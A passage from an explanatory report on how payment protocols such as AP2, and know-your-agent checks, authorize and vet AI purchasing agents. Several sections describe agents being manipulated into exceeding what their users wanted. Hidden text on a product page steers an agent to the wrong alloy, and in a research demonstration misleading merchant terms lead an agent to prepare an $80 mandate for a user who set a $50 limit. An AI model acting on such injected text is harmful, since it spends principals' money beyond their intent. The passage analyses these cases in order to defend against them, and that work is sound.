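Signatures would, however, change the results of the detector in the earlier example, which flagged 190 of 200 agents and 98 of 9,800 people. Suppose 120 of the agents sign their requests, and the supplier stops running the detector on visitors with valid signatures. The detector would then flag 76 of the remaining 80 agents and the same 98 people. Total flags would fall from 288 to 174, but the share that are people would rise from 34% to 56%. As more of the honest agents sign, the supplier has to be more careful about treating a flagged visitor as a machine.

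## Proving what the agent was allowed to buy

The signature from agents.example identifies the agent's operator, but the supplier also needs evidence that the engineering firm allowed the purchase.

OAuth, the web's standard way to give a program limited access to an account, is a natural starting point. Suppose a traveler wants a calendar program to show upcoming flights. The traveler logs in to the airline's website and approves the program's request, and the airline issues the program a token, a piece of data that gives access to the itinerary and nothing else. The program never receives the traveler's password. A related standard, OpenID Connect, adds an ID token, which a service can use to identify the user.

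South and colleagues propose extending both standards to AI agents. The purchasing manager would log in to an identity provider, such as the firm's own login system, and register the agent there. The manager would then sign a delegation token stating what the agent may do and until when. This token would refer to the manager's ID token and a token describing the agent, for example by including a digest of each, so nobody could attach the permission to a different agent. The supplier could verify the tokens through the identity provider before accepting an order.

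*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that ordinary OAuth works well for agents inside a single organization while the user is present, but may fall short when an agent deals with outside companies or works alone. The bracket order involves both. Agents' actions are also often indistinguishable from their users'. South wants agents to prove that they are acting on somebody's behalf while remaining identifiable as agents.

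The permission must also be precise enough for a computer to check, and an instruction like "order some brackets, but don't spend too much" is too vague. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn such an instruction into formal rules, which the user would review and conventional software would enforce.

Somebody has to check each order against the agent's permission, even if the permission is precise. Whether an order is allowed can depend on the item, the circumstances, the current version of the policy and the time, as Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) point out in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*.

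### How Google's protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards.

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among several roles. In the bracket order, the agent shops and the supplier is the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, supplies the means of payment, and a payment processor collects the money for the supplier. The manager gives approval on a "trusted surface," a screen that no AI model controls. One company can play several roles.

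AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the supplier. The payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the wallet company, the payment processor and, where relevant, the card network. If the manager is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the supplier signs the resulting order.
2. The agent's software puts a digest of the signed order in both mandates.
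3. The trusted surface shows the manager the order and the payment. The manager approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The wallet company checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The supplier checks that the checkout mandate matches the order it signed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order.
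6. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

The shared digest ties the payment to the order, so a payment mandate for 40 brackets won't work for an order of 400. It also lets the wallet company approve the payment without seeing what the firm is buying. An employee there could still discover the order by computing digests of likely orders until one matched. To prevent this, AP2 requires the supplier to use a type of signature that includes random data.

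A manager who will be absent instead approves "open" mandates, which set limits on a future order and contain the agent's public key. The agent later assembles an order and signs "closed" mandates for it with its secret key. Each closed mandate includes a digest of the open one, so the companies checking it can trace the order to the manager's approval. They also check that the order is within every limit. A thief who copied the open mandate couldn't use it without the agent's secret key.

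Each receipt records whether the order or payment succeeded and when, along with a digest of the closed mandate. The supplier's receipt for a successful order can also include the order number.

#### Whose signature is it?

AP2 allows two arrangements for the manager's approval. In one, an outside issuer gives the manager a digital credential, and the trusted surface uses it to sign. In the other, the software company obtains the manager's approval and then signs with its own key. The second is simpler, but the supplier has to trust the software company's claim that the manager agreed, which makes it little better than the signed requests in the previous section.

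Neither arrangement shows that the manager is authorized to commit the firm's money. The manager may have changed jobs, or the firm may have lowered their spending limit. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose checking a company's current record of who is authorized to do what before each payment. They work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, but the problem is real and predates AI agents. In the bracket order, the supplier can at least compare the manager's name with the contacts on a two-year-old account.

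### Checking the bracket order

Suppose the manager approves open mandates at noon on December 1 for forty brackets costing up to $5,000, with a deadline of 6 p.m. The agent places the order at 3 p.m. and pays with the firm's card.

| Check | What the manager approved | What the agent sent | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Open mandates containing the agent's public key | Closed mandates signed with the matching secret key | Supplier and wallet company |
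| Principal | A credential in the purchasing manager's name | An order on the engineering firm's account | Supplier, using its own records |
| Supplier | brackets.example only | brackets.example | Supplier and wallet company |
| Item | 40 of item FB-207 | 40 of item FB-207 | Supplier |
| Amount | At most $5,000 | $4,200 | Wallet company |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. | 3 p.m. | Supplier and wallet company |
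| Prior use | No permission to reuse | No earlier order | Wallet company, if it keeps a record |

The order passes. An order for $6,200 would fail the amount check, and one for 400 brackets would fail the item check whatever it cost.

The supplier normally doesn't see the $5,000 limit, because it is in the payment mandate. That suits the firm, since a supplier that knew the limit might raise its price. But the supplier then relies on the wallet company to check the amount. Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, suggests a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let the agent prove the price is within the limit without revealing the limit. The design runs on a blockchain, and Acharya analyzes its security only in words. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández have built a working prototype of parts of a similar idea.

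The item check is awkward for custom parts. The standard AP2 rule compares item numbers and exact quantities, which works well for catalog goods such as sneakers. A custom bracket has no item number until the supplier creates one, so the supplier would have to quote for the drawings before the manager signed the mandate. If the agent were choosing among five suppliers, the mandate would need an item number from each. Developers can define new rules, such as one that matches a digest of the drawings, but a supplier's software must treat any rule it doesn't recognize as failed.

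Small software errors could also undo the limit. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, so $5,000 is written as 500000. Yet the example beside that definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet company that made the same mistake would read the firm's limit as $500,000.

If the supplier can't tell whether an order meets the rules, it can return an error that brings the manager back to approve the order directly. For unusual orders, this seems better than guessing.

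### When the agent orders twice

Suppose the connection drops just after the supplier accepts the order. The agent receives no confirmation, so it orders again. Each order costs $4,200, within the $5,000 limit. If nobody enforces single use, the firm gets eighty brackets and a bill for $8,400.

A supplier can easily catch an exact copy of a mandate it has already accepted. It can send the original receipt again, so an honest retry succeeds without a second charge. But if the agent starts a new checkout, the supplier signs a new order with a new digest and the agent signs new closed mandates, which aren't copies of the earlier ones. The only way to spot the repeat is to have a record that the agent has already used the open mandate.

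AP2's rule for this applies to the agent's software, which must not sign a second order until it has a signed rejection of the first. The wallet company, the card network and the payment processor may reject overlapping orders, but they don't have to. The AP2 documentation says to treat every AI agent as a potential attacker, so it seems strange to leave the only compulsory safeguard on the agent's side. The documentation does suggest having conventional code check each mandate before signing it, which would handle the dropped connection if the operator wrote the code well.

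For repeated purchases, AP2 has a separate budget rule that limits total spending. If the manager had allowed repeat orders within a $5,000 budget, the first order would have left $800 and the second would have failed. Somebody still has to keep the running total, and two orders that arrive together can both pass if the software checks both before updating the total. Blackburn and colleagues recommend reserving the money before approving the payment, so that only $800 is available for the second order.

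The wallet company should probably keep this record, because if the mandate allowed several suppliers, each would know only about its own orders. Even the wallet company would miss some payments if the manager allowed the agent to use cards from two wallets.

#### Tests of replay protection

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tested what happens when mandates are misused in this way. The researchers, who work at eBay, simulated agents sending mandates to a mock merchant. They covered repeated use for the same purchase and two kinds of attempt to use a mandate for a different one. They then compared four ways of checking mandates:

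| What the software checked | Repeats of the same purchase | Use for a different purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Stopped none | Stopped none |
| Also single use | Stopped all | Not stopped |
| Also the context: task, agent, merchant and permitted action | Not stopped | Stopped all |
| Also both | Stopped all | Stopped all |

These clean results mostly follow from logic, since software will always find reuse if it checks correctly and never will if it doesn't check. They are still useful for showing that neither protection replaces the other. The simulation also didn't involve real payment companies, whose records might be out of date or spread over several computers.

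Lan and colleagues studied AP2 version 0.1. In version 0.2, the payment mandate includes the seller's name and the digest of the signed order, so an attempt to use the mandate for a different purchase should now fail if everyone performs the required checks. Whether a mandate can be used more than once still depends partly on the companies involved.

The protection takes little time or memory. Checking a mandate took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second, most of it spent on the signature. The list of used mandates took up about 12 megabytes at its largest, but the test lasted only ten seconds. A service that ran continuously at that rate and kept each entry for five minutes would need about 30 times as much, or 360 megabytes, which is still modest. As with nonces, a mandate that lasts for weeks needs a record that lasts as long.

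*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) also lists replay among 48 threats to version 0.2. It rates the severity at 6.3 out of 10 for a single shopping agent. The rating rises to 6.7 when several agents work together, because they can use the same mandate at once. Both scores are in the medium range. However, the scoring method averages a conventional severity rating, which is 8.9 for replay, with a rating of how much AI agents add to the problem. A serious flaw that has little to do with AI therefore gets a modest score, so a payment company should probably give replay a higher priority than its score suggests.

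### A permitted order that nobody wanted

Suppose hidden text on a product page causes the agent to choose the wrong alloy. If the manager's mandate lists several acceptable versions of the bracket and the price is under $5,000, the order still passes every check.

None of the designers claims to prevent this. The AP2 documentation assumes that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, and relies on the limits to cap the damage. Acharya concedes that an agent can still act undesirably within its permitted scope, and Lan and colleagues list this as a problem their checks cannot catch. A mandate is valuable mainly because it puts a known limit on losses, so the manager can lose at most $5,000 on bad brackets.

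Signed limits on what an agent may buy only work if the limits are right, and an attacker may be able to influence them. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this on their own test system. In their scenario, a user asked an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. Misleading terms from the merchant led the agent to prepare a mandate for up to $80, with no restriction on who could receive the money. The approval screen presented the extra $30 as a margin for checkout costs, and the user accepted. The merchant then charged $80, and every signature was valid.

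The demonstration depended on an earlier change to the agent's instructions that weakened a check meant to catch such differences. The researchers also built their own test system because no complete public AP2 system was available. The result shows that the problem can occur, but doesn't measure how often it would. The researchers recommend that conventional software compare the proposed mandate with the user's original limit, and that the approval screen show the exact maximum and warn if the mandate doesn't restrict who gets paid.

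Tighter mandates also help, but while AP2's standard rules can restrict the seller, the items, the price and the payment date, they can't restrict the delivery address. A manipulated agent could order the right brackets at the right price and send them to a stranger. A developer could add a rule for addresses. Until that is common, the supplier should compare the address with those on earlier orders, as it would for any customer.

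The manager could also approve every finished order, but South warns that people who face thousands of approval requests will start accepting them by reflex. As with face checks, it makes more sense to require the manager's approval only for unusual orders.

### What other schemes reveal about the customer

AP2 is not the only scheme for agent purchases, and the alternatives differ a great deal in what the seller learns about the principal:

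| Scheme | What the seller learns about the principal | What limits the payment |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A user approved the order or its limits, or a company vouches that a user did | Signed mandates |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The contact and delivery details that the shopping platform passes on | A payment token for one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry time |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A cardholder has enabled a registered agent to use the card | A card token tied to the agent |
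| KYAPay | Identity details that the token's issuer has verified | The amount in a payment token |
| x402 | The address of a cryptocurrency wallet | The exact payment that the wallet signs |

The Agentic Commerce Protocol comes from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. Its *Changelog* (2025) dates the first release to September 29, 2025, and lists one specification for checkout and another for delegated payment. The shopping platform obtains a restricted payment token for the purchase and passes it to the seller. This protects the buyer's card well, because a stolen token is of little use elsewhere. But the seller gets no statement signed by the buyer, so it relies on the platform for evidence that the buyer agreed.

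Mastercard Agent Pay adapts the tokens that already replace card numbers in phone payments. The seller can tell that an approved agent is paying, but learns little more about the cardholder than in an ordinary online purchase. If the agent uses a company card, the seller might not even learn which employee requested the purchase.

KYAPay, from the payments company Skyfire, comes closest to a customer check. Its tokens can carry a payment and also identify the principal and the agent's operator. How reliable this identification is depends on what the issuer verified, since a confirmed email address is much weaker evidence than a confirmed company registration.

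x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced, is at the other extreme. A server answers a request with a price, and the agent sends back a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin. The seller gets its money without needing to know who the customer is. That makes sense for a few cents' worth of data. A bracket supplier would have no one to call about an unclear drawing and no name to screen against sanctions lists.

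Sellers can combine some of these schemes. The AP2 documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is absent, so the seller receives a mandate as well as the payment. AP2 leaves sellers to decide which agents to deal with, and signed requests and registries such as Visa's can help them choose.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

In a dispute, an investigator would collect both mandates and both receipts. They would verify the signatures, recompute the digest of the supplier's signed order, and confirm that the digest appears in both mandates and that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the documents are good evidence of what the manager approved and what the supplier agreed to deliver.

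The companies must keep the documents in their original form, because even a harmless formatting change would alter the digest. AP2 doesn't specify how long to keep them or how an investigator can obtain them. Aviv and colleagues note other gaps, including missing records of how the user gave consent and privacy rules that may require a company to delete evidence. On a marketplace, the mandate may name only the marketplace, even if an unnamed seller caused the problem.

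The evidence is much better for some disputes than for others. If the firm denies approving any order, a mandate signed with the manager's credential is strong evidence that it did, unless someone stole the credential. If the agent ordered twice, two receipts that trace back to one single-use mandate support the firm. If the agent chose the wrong alloy from a list the manager approved, the mandate supports the supplier. The mandate can't show whether hidden text influenced the agent, so an investigator would need the operator's records of what the agent read and did.

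AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss. That depends on existing law, card network rules and contracts, most of which predate AI agents.

In the US, federal law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50. The limit also applies to business cards, although a company with at least ten employee cards can agree to accept more liability. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gained nothing from it. A thief's order would clearly qualify. The order for the wrong alloy probably would not, because the manager gave the agent permission to buy. The second order is harder to classify because the manager had authorized the agent, but only for one purchase.

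Consumers who pay by debit card have separate protections, but these generally don't cover payments made by someone the consumer gave the card or login to, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting payments from that person. A bank might argue that this exception also applies when a consumer gives a login to an agent's operator. The protections don't cover the engineering firm's business account.

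If the cardholder isn't liable, card network rules determine whether the card's issuing bank or the seller bears the loss. For online orders, the seller usually bears fraud losses unless the bank ran an extra identity check at checkout. A network might treat the seller more favorably if there is a valid AP2 mandate, but the protocol can't require it to.

For an order on 30-day terms, the supplier and the firm would turn to contract law. US law generally accepts contracts that software makes on someone's behalf, so the firm would probably owe $4,200 for the first order. Whether it owed another $4,200 for the second could depend on what the supplier knew. If the supplier had received a single-use mandate, it would find it hard to argue that it reasonably believed the firm wanted eighty brackets. It would have a better case if it had seen only a valid API key.

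The firm might recover some of its loss from the software company, depending on their contract. But someone would still be left with forty custom brackets that no other customer wants, so a phone call before production would cost much less than winning the dispute.

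## Vetting agents and the people responsible for them

A phone call can settle one doubtful order, but a card network that approves agents for thousands of shops must check them in advance. Payment companies call this a know-your-agent (KYA) check. It covers who runs an agent, whom it acts for and what it may do. KYA has no agreed standard yet, and the published versions involve very different amounts of work.

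### What to check before issuing a credential

Suppose the software company that runs the engineering firm's agent asks a card network to add the agent to its registry. The network first has to identify the company, because the company's signature identifies only a web address. The network can look the company up in an official register, identify its owners and screen them against sanctions lists, as a bank would. It can also ask the company to publish a random code at agents.example, which ties the legal entity to the web address.

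The network may also need to link the agent to its principal. The purchasing manager would log in to the firm's account and confirm that the agent acts for the firm, and the network would record the agent's public key beside the firm's name. Many people instead give the agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns that shared passwords make it hard to hold anyone accountable for a transaction. They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. They concede this is harder with consumers, because a business has little control over the agents its customers use. They expect password sharing to continue unless the secure method is also easy.

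*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for vetting the agent itself. It is a working draft whose lead author was acting head of the US regulator of national banks. Hsu and colleagues argue that an issuer should vet a deployment rather than a product, because the same product is a much smaller risk with read-only access to a test system than with live payment credentials. The record of a deployment includes the model and its version, the software around it, its tools and credentials, where it runs, and the person accountable for it.

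The institution then makes a claim about the limits within which the agent works reliably. Hsu and colleagues write the scope of that claim for a deployment D as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). For the bracket agent, it might look like this:

| Symbol | Meaning | The bracket agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | Autonomy tier | T4: buys without asking, and software blocks anything outside its limits |
| O | Operating domain | Metal parts, from suppliers the firm has approved |
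| A⁺ | Permitted actions | Requesting quotes and placing orders |
| A⁻ | Prohibited actions | Opening accounts and changing delivery addresses |
| C | Controls | A $5,000 limit outside the agent, a log and a way to stop the agent |

Each part of the claim leads to a test the agent can fail. If the agent's credentials would let it open an account, the claim about its actions is false even if it has never opened one. If the firm had claimed tier T2, in which a person approves every important step, a log full of instant approvals would count against that claim. Failing one safety requirement blocks the profile, however well the agent does on average.

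Testing before approval has limits, though. An agent that handled 100 test orders without a mistake could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, or six bad orders a year for a firm that places 200. Gordon cites the International Monetary Fund's observation that an agent can give different answers to the same prompt, so one correct order doesn't guarantee another. The issuer therefore has to keep monitoring the agent after approval, for instance by collecting complaints and checking for orders outside the approved limits.

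The network also needs to be able to withdraw approval at the right level. If the purchasing manager leaves the firm, the network may only need to remove the manager's link to the agent, which can keep serving other customers. If an attacker has taken over one of the agent's tools, the network should suspend the agent. If the software company turns out to be a front for fraud, the network has to revoke every credential the company holds.

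### Where the published frameworks differ

Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced on September 10, 2026 that they are working on a joint framework. According to Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), each agent would link to a validated operator, cardholder or business and have to meet common security and behavior requirements, and the networks would monitor it continuously. Because the link could be to any of these three parties, an investigator might trace one agent to a software company and another to the person who paid.

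Ant also has its own framework, which certifies what an agent may do and gives it a changing trust rating that controls how much autonomy it gets, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*. This could limit the damage from a new agent. But if the rating rises with uneventful use, an impostor could earn a good one by making small, honest purchases.

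The Hong Kong telecoms company HKT plans an "Agentic ID" that would bind every agent to a verified person or business, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *HKT to participate in GenA.I. Sandbox++ to develop AI Agent identity verification* (2026).

| Framework | Who is accountable | What it covers about the agent | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Mastercard and Visa | An operator, cardholder or business | Security and behavior | Continuous monitoring |
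| HKT's Agentic ID | A verified person or business that the agent acts for | Registration and identity | An audit trail |
| Reliability profiles from Hsu and colleagues | An owner at the institution that deploys the agent | Model, tools, credentials and limits | An expiry date, and retesting after important changes |

HKT's plan mostly aims to identify the responsible party, while the reliability profile mostly covers how well the agent behaves. A supplier needs the responsible party's identity to collect an unpaid bill, and evidence of the agent's reliability to avoid an order for 400 brackets when the customer wanted 40. Hsu and colleagues treat identity as a separate layer that their profile doesn't replace.

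A supplier should also ask who tested the agent. Under the proposal from Hsu and colleagues, a Level 1 profile rests on the institution's own evidence about its agent, which may be accurate but is not independent. Level 2 requires tests on the actual deployment, and Level 3 requires a qualified independent assessor to run them.

### Three ways to find someone accountable

Suppose an agent orders $4,200 of brackets on credit, someone collects them, and nobody pays. How much an investigator can find out depends on how the issuer linked the agent to a person or company.

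Vetting the software company that operates the agent is the cheapest method, because one check covers all of the company's customers. An investigator learns the company's legal name and can ask for its records. Those records may identify the customer, but they may not if the company let people sign up with only an email address.

Binding the agent to a principal who has passed a KYC check gives the investigator a name much sooner. The supplier may not see that name. HKT plans to use zero-knowledge proofs, so a supplier might learn only that a verified business is responsible, and the investigator would then have to get the name from the issuer. The main weakness is that the original check could have accepted a stolen identity.

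A third method is to prove that some unique human stands behind the agent, without naming that person.

| Method | What the supplier learns | What an investigator can recover | Where the trail may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting the operator | A known company runs the agent | The operator's name, then a customer account from its records | The operator never checked its customer |
| Binding to a principal who has passed KYC | A verified person or business is responsible | The principal's name, from the supplier or the issuer | The identity was stolen |
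| Proving a unique human | A real person is behind the agent | Other orders by the same person at the same supplier | Nobody recorded a name |

A supplier that takes an order on credit from an agent should want the agent linked to a verified principal. Knowing the operator as well would help if the buying firm says that its agent malfunctioned.

### Proving that a unique human is involved

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who hasn't obtained another from the same issuer. The issuer has to recognize people who apply twice, for example by comparing each applicant's eye scan with earlier ones. The holder's phone keeps a secret number, and the issuer adds a matching public value to its list of members.

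When the holder or their agent visits a service, the phone combines the secret with a number that represents the service. In a simplified version, it raises the service's number to the power of the secret, divides by 23 and takes the remainder. If the secret is 6 and the bracket supplier's number is 5, the phone calculates 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8. At another shop, whose number is 7, it calculates 7⁶ = 117,649, which leaves a remainder of 4.

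The supplier therefore always knows this person as 8, and the other shop knows them as 4. With realistically large numbers, the two businesses could not tell that their tags belong to the same customer. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the tag comes from a secret on the issuer's list, without revealing which secret. The phone can also certify an agent's public key, so the agent can show the proof while its owner is away.

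This works well for enforcing a limit per person. If someone sends 50 agents to claim a free trial, all 50 have the same tag, so the service can limit them to one trial. It works much less well for the bracket order because, as with x402, the supplier gets no customer name. After a fraud, the supplier could find and block other orders with the tag 8, but it couldn't usefully warn other suppliers, because the person has a different tag at each one. People can also sell or lend their credentials, so the tag may belong to a stranger who was paid $20 rather than to the person behind the order.

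The best-known project of this kind is World, which Sam Altman co-founded and which scans people's irises. On October 18, 2026, it announced a package for banks meant to help businesses tell whether an agent represents an actual person, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026). FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) lists three components: the World ID app, a version for Zoom calls, and AgentKit, which covers agents. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that the package combines cryptographic credentials with liveness checks.

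The launch shows that World sees a market among banks, not that the tools reduce fraud. A bank that adopted the tools would still have to run its usual customer checks. They might be more useful for video calls, where a bank employee already knows the customer's name and mainly needs to rule out a deepfake.

### What companies have tested so far

The joint framework from Ant, Mastercard and Visa has no published test results. The companies have announced principles and said they will explore ways to work together, partly through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convened. Reuters reports that each company will keep its own approval and risk-management processes. Mastercard might therefore have less to check if Visa has already approved an agent, but it could still refuse that agent.

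In August 2026, Hong Kong's regulators selected HKT's payments arm for a trial of how to register and verify agents that start payments, top up digital wallets or transfer money between people. HKT's announcement describes the plan but contains no results. According to Retail Banker International, the trial is part of a larger program whose first group of 36 projects was chosen from nearly 100 proposals and involves 30 financial institutions. If the regulators publish comparable results from those projects, the results could become the best available evidence on KYA checks.

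Two pilots had gone further by November. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes one, a live pilot in which agents pay invoices the buyer has already approved. The payments company Billtrust authenticates the agent through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and another company, BILL, completes the payment.

The other pilot involved Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and the Korean card issuer Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed the euros in a Frankfurt account and could request currency exchanges. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared each request with a signed mandate. Kinexys's own agent could then carry out the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it. The companies have completed the initial phase.

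Daly gives no performance figures for either pilot. The pilots are evidence that companies can connect these systems, but not of how well the checks keep out impostors. A pilot could process 500 payments without a problem because nobody attacked it. More useful results would include how many unauthorized requests testers sent, how many got through, and how many legitimate agents the system refused.

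Both pilots were also easier than the bracket order. In the invoice pilot, the buyer had already approved the bill, and in the currency pilot, one known agent dealt with one bank. Daly thinks agents that choose suppliers and negotiate terms on their own are far off.

Existing fraud controls may block legitimate agents, which is a good commercial reason to continue. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub told Daly that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server looks suspicious, even though it is routine for an agent. A reliable KYA check would let a bank treat an agent's routine purchase differently from a fraudulent one.

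### What regulators and standards bodies ask

NIST's main work on agent identity is still at the planning stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks for comments on a possible demonstration project. Its questions include what information an agent's identity needs, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, how to revoke keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to keep tamper-proof records that lead back to a human's approval.

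The project focuses on agents inside an organization and the systems they use. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases may include public-facing ones. It could help the engineering firm control its purchasing agent, but it won't give the bracket supplier a way to assess an agent that visits its website.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, and in November it was still planning the demonstration, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. It has published a summary of the comments and accepts further feedback on a rolling basis, as the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, explains. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," which the page uses in place of "AI.")

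Standards for tying agents to people and companies are also at an early stage. The NIST post mentions the FIDO Alliance's work on agent credentials bound to a user's identity. GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, and the face-verification company iProov are working on related ways to establish trust and human approval, according to McConvey's *Agents are going rogue* (2026).

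The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's central banking institution, is asking questions closer to the supplier's. On November 2 it launched Project SAGE to study ways to verify an agent's identity and authority in areas that include corporate procurement, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026). In a discussion paper on banks' use of agents published the same day, the HKMA asks who should be responsible, whether Hong Kong needs a central registry of trusted agents, and what know-your-agent (KYA) standards should contain, as 金融界's *香港金管局公布四项金融科技措施 涵盖AI代理及跨境支付等* (2026) reports. The HKMA has not required a registry.

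The HKMA has been firmer about responsibility. Its head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, said it would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine caused a failure of internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). That gives banks a strong reason to vet their agents, whatever happens to the registry.

US banks have less guidance. Hsu and colleagues note that the April 2026 federal guidance on managing model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI. They worry that regulators will respond with overly blunt rules if a serious incident happens before there is a shared framework.

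### When an approved agent changes

The software company could replace the model behind its purchasing agent the day after the card network approved the agent. The agent would keep its key and its signatures would still be valid, so neither the network nor the supplier would notice.

Hsu and colleagues would sort changes to an agent by whether they void the original approval, require partial retesting, or make no difference. For the bracket agent, a new model might void the approval, a new tool for comparing prices might require a retest of purchasing, and a new logo would change nothing.

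Changes to an agent after its approval are hard to detect. The agent's credential could include a digest of its approved configuration, so that adding a tool would produce a mismatch. But this works only if the software that calculates the digest is trustworthy and has access to the whole configuration. If another company hosts the model and updates it under the same name, the software company may not know that anything has changed.

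Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a changed agent can run before the network rechecks it. If checks happen every 30 days and a change is equally likely on any day, that time will average about 15 days. Weekly checks would reduce that to three or four days but take about four times as much work. Monitoring might catch a badly behaved agent sooner, though probably not one whose new fault appears only in rare situations.

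Individual checks also become impractical when employees can build agents themselves. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are doing so on a shared platform. They propose assessing the platform once, to confirm that it limits what any of its agents can do. Each agent's profile would then refer to the platform's profile.

This saves a lot of work and addresses faults that separate checks would miss, such as a compromised tool that every agent shares. But if one agent breached the ceiling, the profiles of all the others would be void. A bank might then have to stop thousands of agents at once, or be tempted to decide that the breach didn't count. The platform assessment also covers only containment, so it doesn't show that any particular agent is good at buying brackets.

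### Chains of agents

The purchasing agent might ask another company's agent to find a supplier, and that agent might hire a third to place the order. The supplier would deal only with the third. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that each agent may also depend on a model, a data provider and a wallet company. Gong argues that checking whether an account was authorized is no longer enough, and that every step that affects the money has to stay within what the principal allowed.

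Each agent should pass on no more authority than it has, but that rule alone doesn't protect the firm. If the purchasing agent has a $5,000 limit and lets two helpers spend $5,000 each, both can show a permission that looks valid, and the firm could owe $10,000. To prevent this, the agent would have to divide the money, for example $4,300 for brackets and $700 for delivery, or a system outside the agents would have to keep a running total of their spending.

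The NIST post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry authorization through a chain and help narrow it at each step. Hsu and colleagues would also record which agents may delegate, what a second agent may do for the first, and how credentials pass between them. Keeping these records is feasible if the firm chooses the agents in advance, but much harder if an agent recruits helpers from the open web. For purchases, it would be safer to forbid such recruitment or allow only agents from a registry.

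After harm occurs, an investigator has to trace the chain back from the agent that placed the order. Suppose the third agent's operator has a verified identity and good records, but the second agent's operator can't be found. The investigator may never reach the engineering firm, even though its purchasing agent was fully vetted. Sending the firm's signed permission along with the order would avoid this, because the supplier would have a copy.

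There is little evidence so far on how such arrangements work in practice. The Kinexys pilot tested one agent dealing with another, and in later phases the company plans to test one agent dealing with several.

### Open-source agents with no company behind them

Anyone can download an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, change it and run it on their own computer. The programmers who wrote it don't know who is using it and can't revoke a copy. If the purchasing manager ran one on a work laptop, the firm would be both operator and principal.

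A registry designed for software companies may be unable to admit such an agent. Binding it to a verified principal works better. The firm could register a public key for the manager's copy, so the supplier would know whom to bill. But the registration couldn't show that the copy is safe. Even if an expert had examined the published version of OpenClaw, the manager might have added a tool or removed a safeguard.

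Where an agent runs also affects how easily it can be identified and managed. According to the NIST post, cloud services may be able to use secure hardware to help identify an agent, whereas agents on people's own computers are harder to manage centrally. An agent that uses its manager's local account can also act as the manager and access everything the manager can. NIST recommends confining such agents so that they can use only what they need.

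One response is to give every agent an identity. In March 2026, HKGAI, a Hong Kong AI research center, presented plans for a "governed" network of agents, amid concerns in China about OpenClaw's security and access to data. The Star's *HKGAI to launch world's first governed AI agent network amid OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) reports an argument from the presentation that nobody can define the limits of an agent's authority unless the agent has a social identity. That seems too strong, since the engineering firm can limit a purchase to $5,000 without giving its agent one. Such a network can only help services recognize the agents that have joined, because it can't make people register their copies.

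If nobody will take responsibility for an agent, the supplier can refuse the order or ask for payment in advance. Prepayment would protect the supplier from an unpaid bill for forty brackets, but the supplier would still not know whether sanctions law allowed it to ship them.

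## Customer checks at DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and manufacturers

Payment in advance protects a seller against an unpaid bill, but some sellers also have to worry about what the customer will do with the product. A DNA synthesis company receives a genetic sequence as a text file, builds the molecule and ships it. Most orders are routine research supplies, but a few kinds of sequence could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The company can't recall the DNA after shipping it, whereas a bank can freeze an account if it has doubts about the customer.

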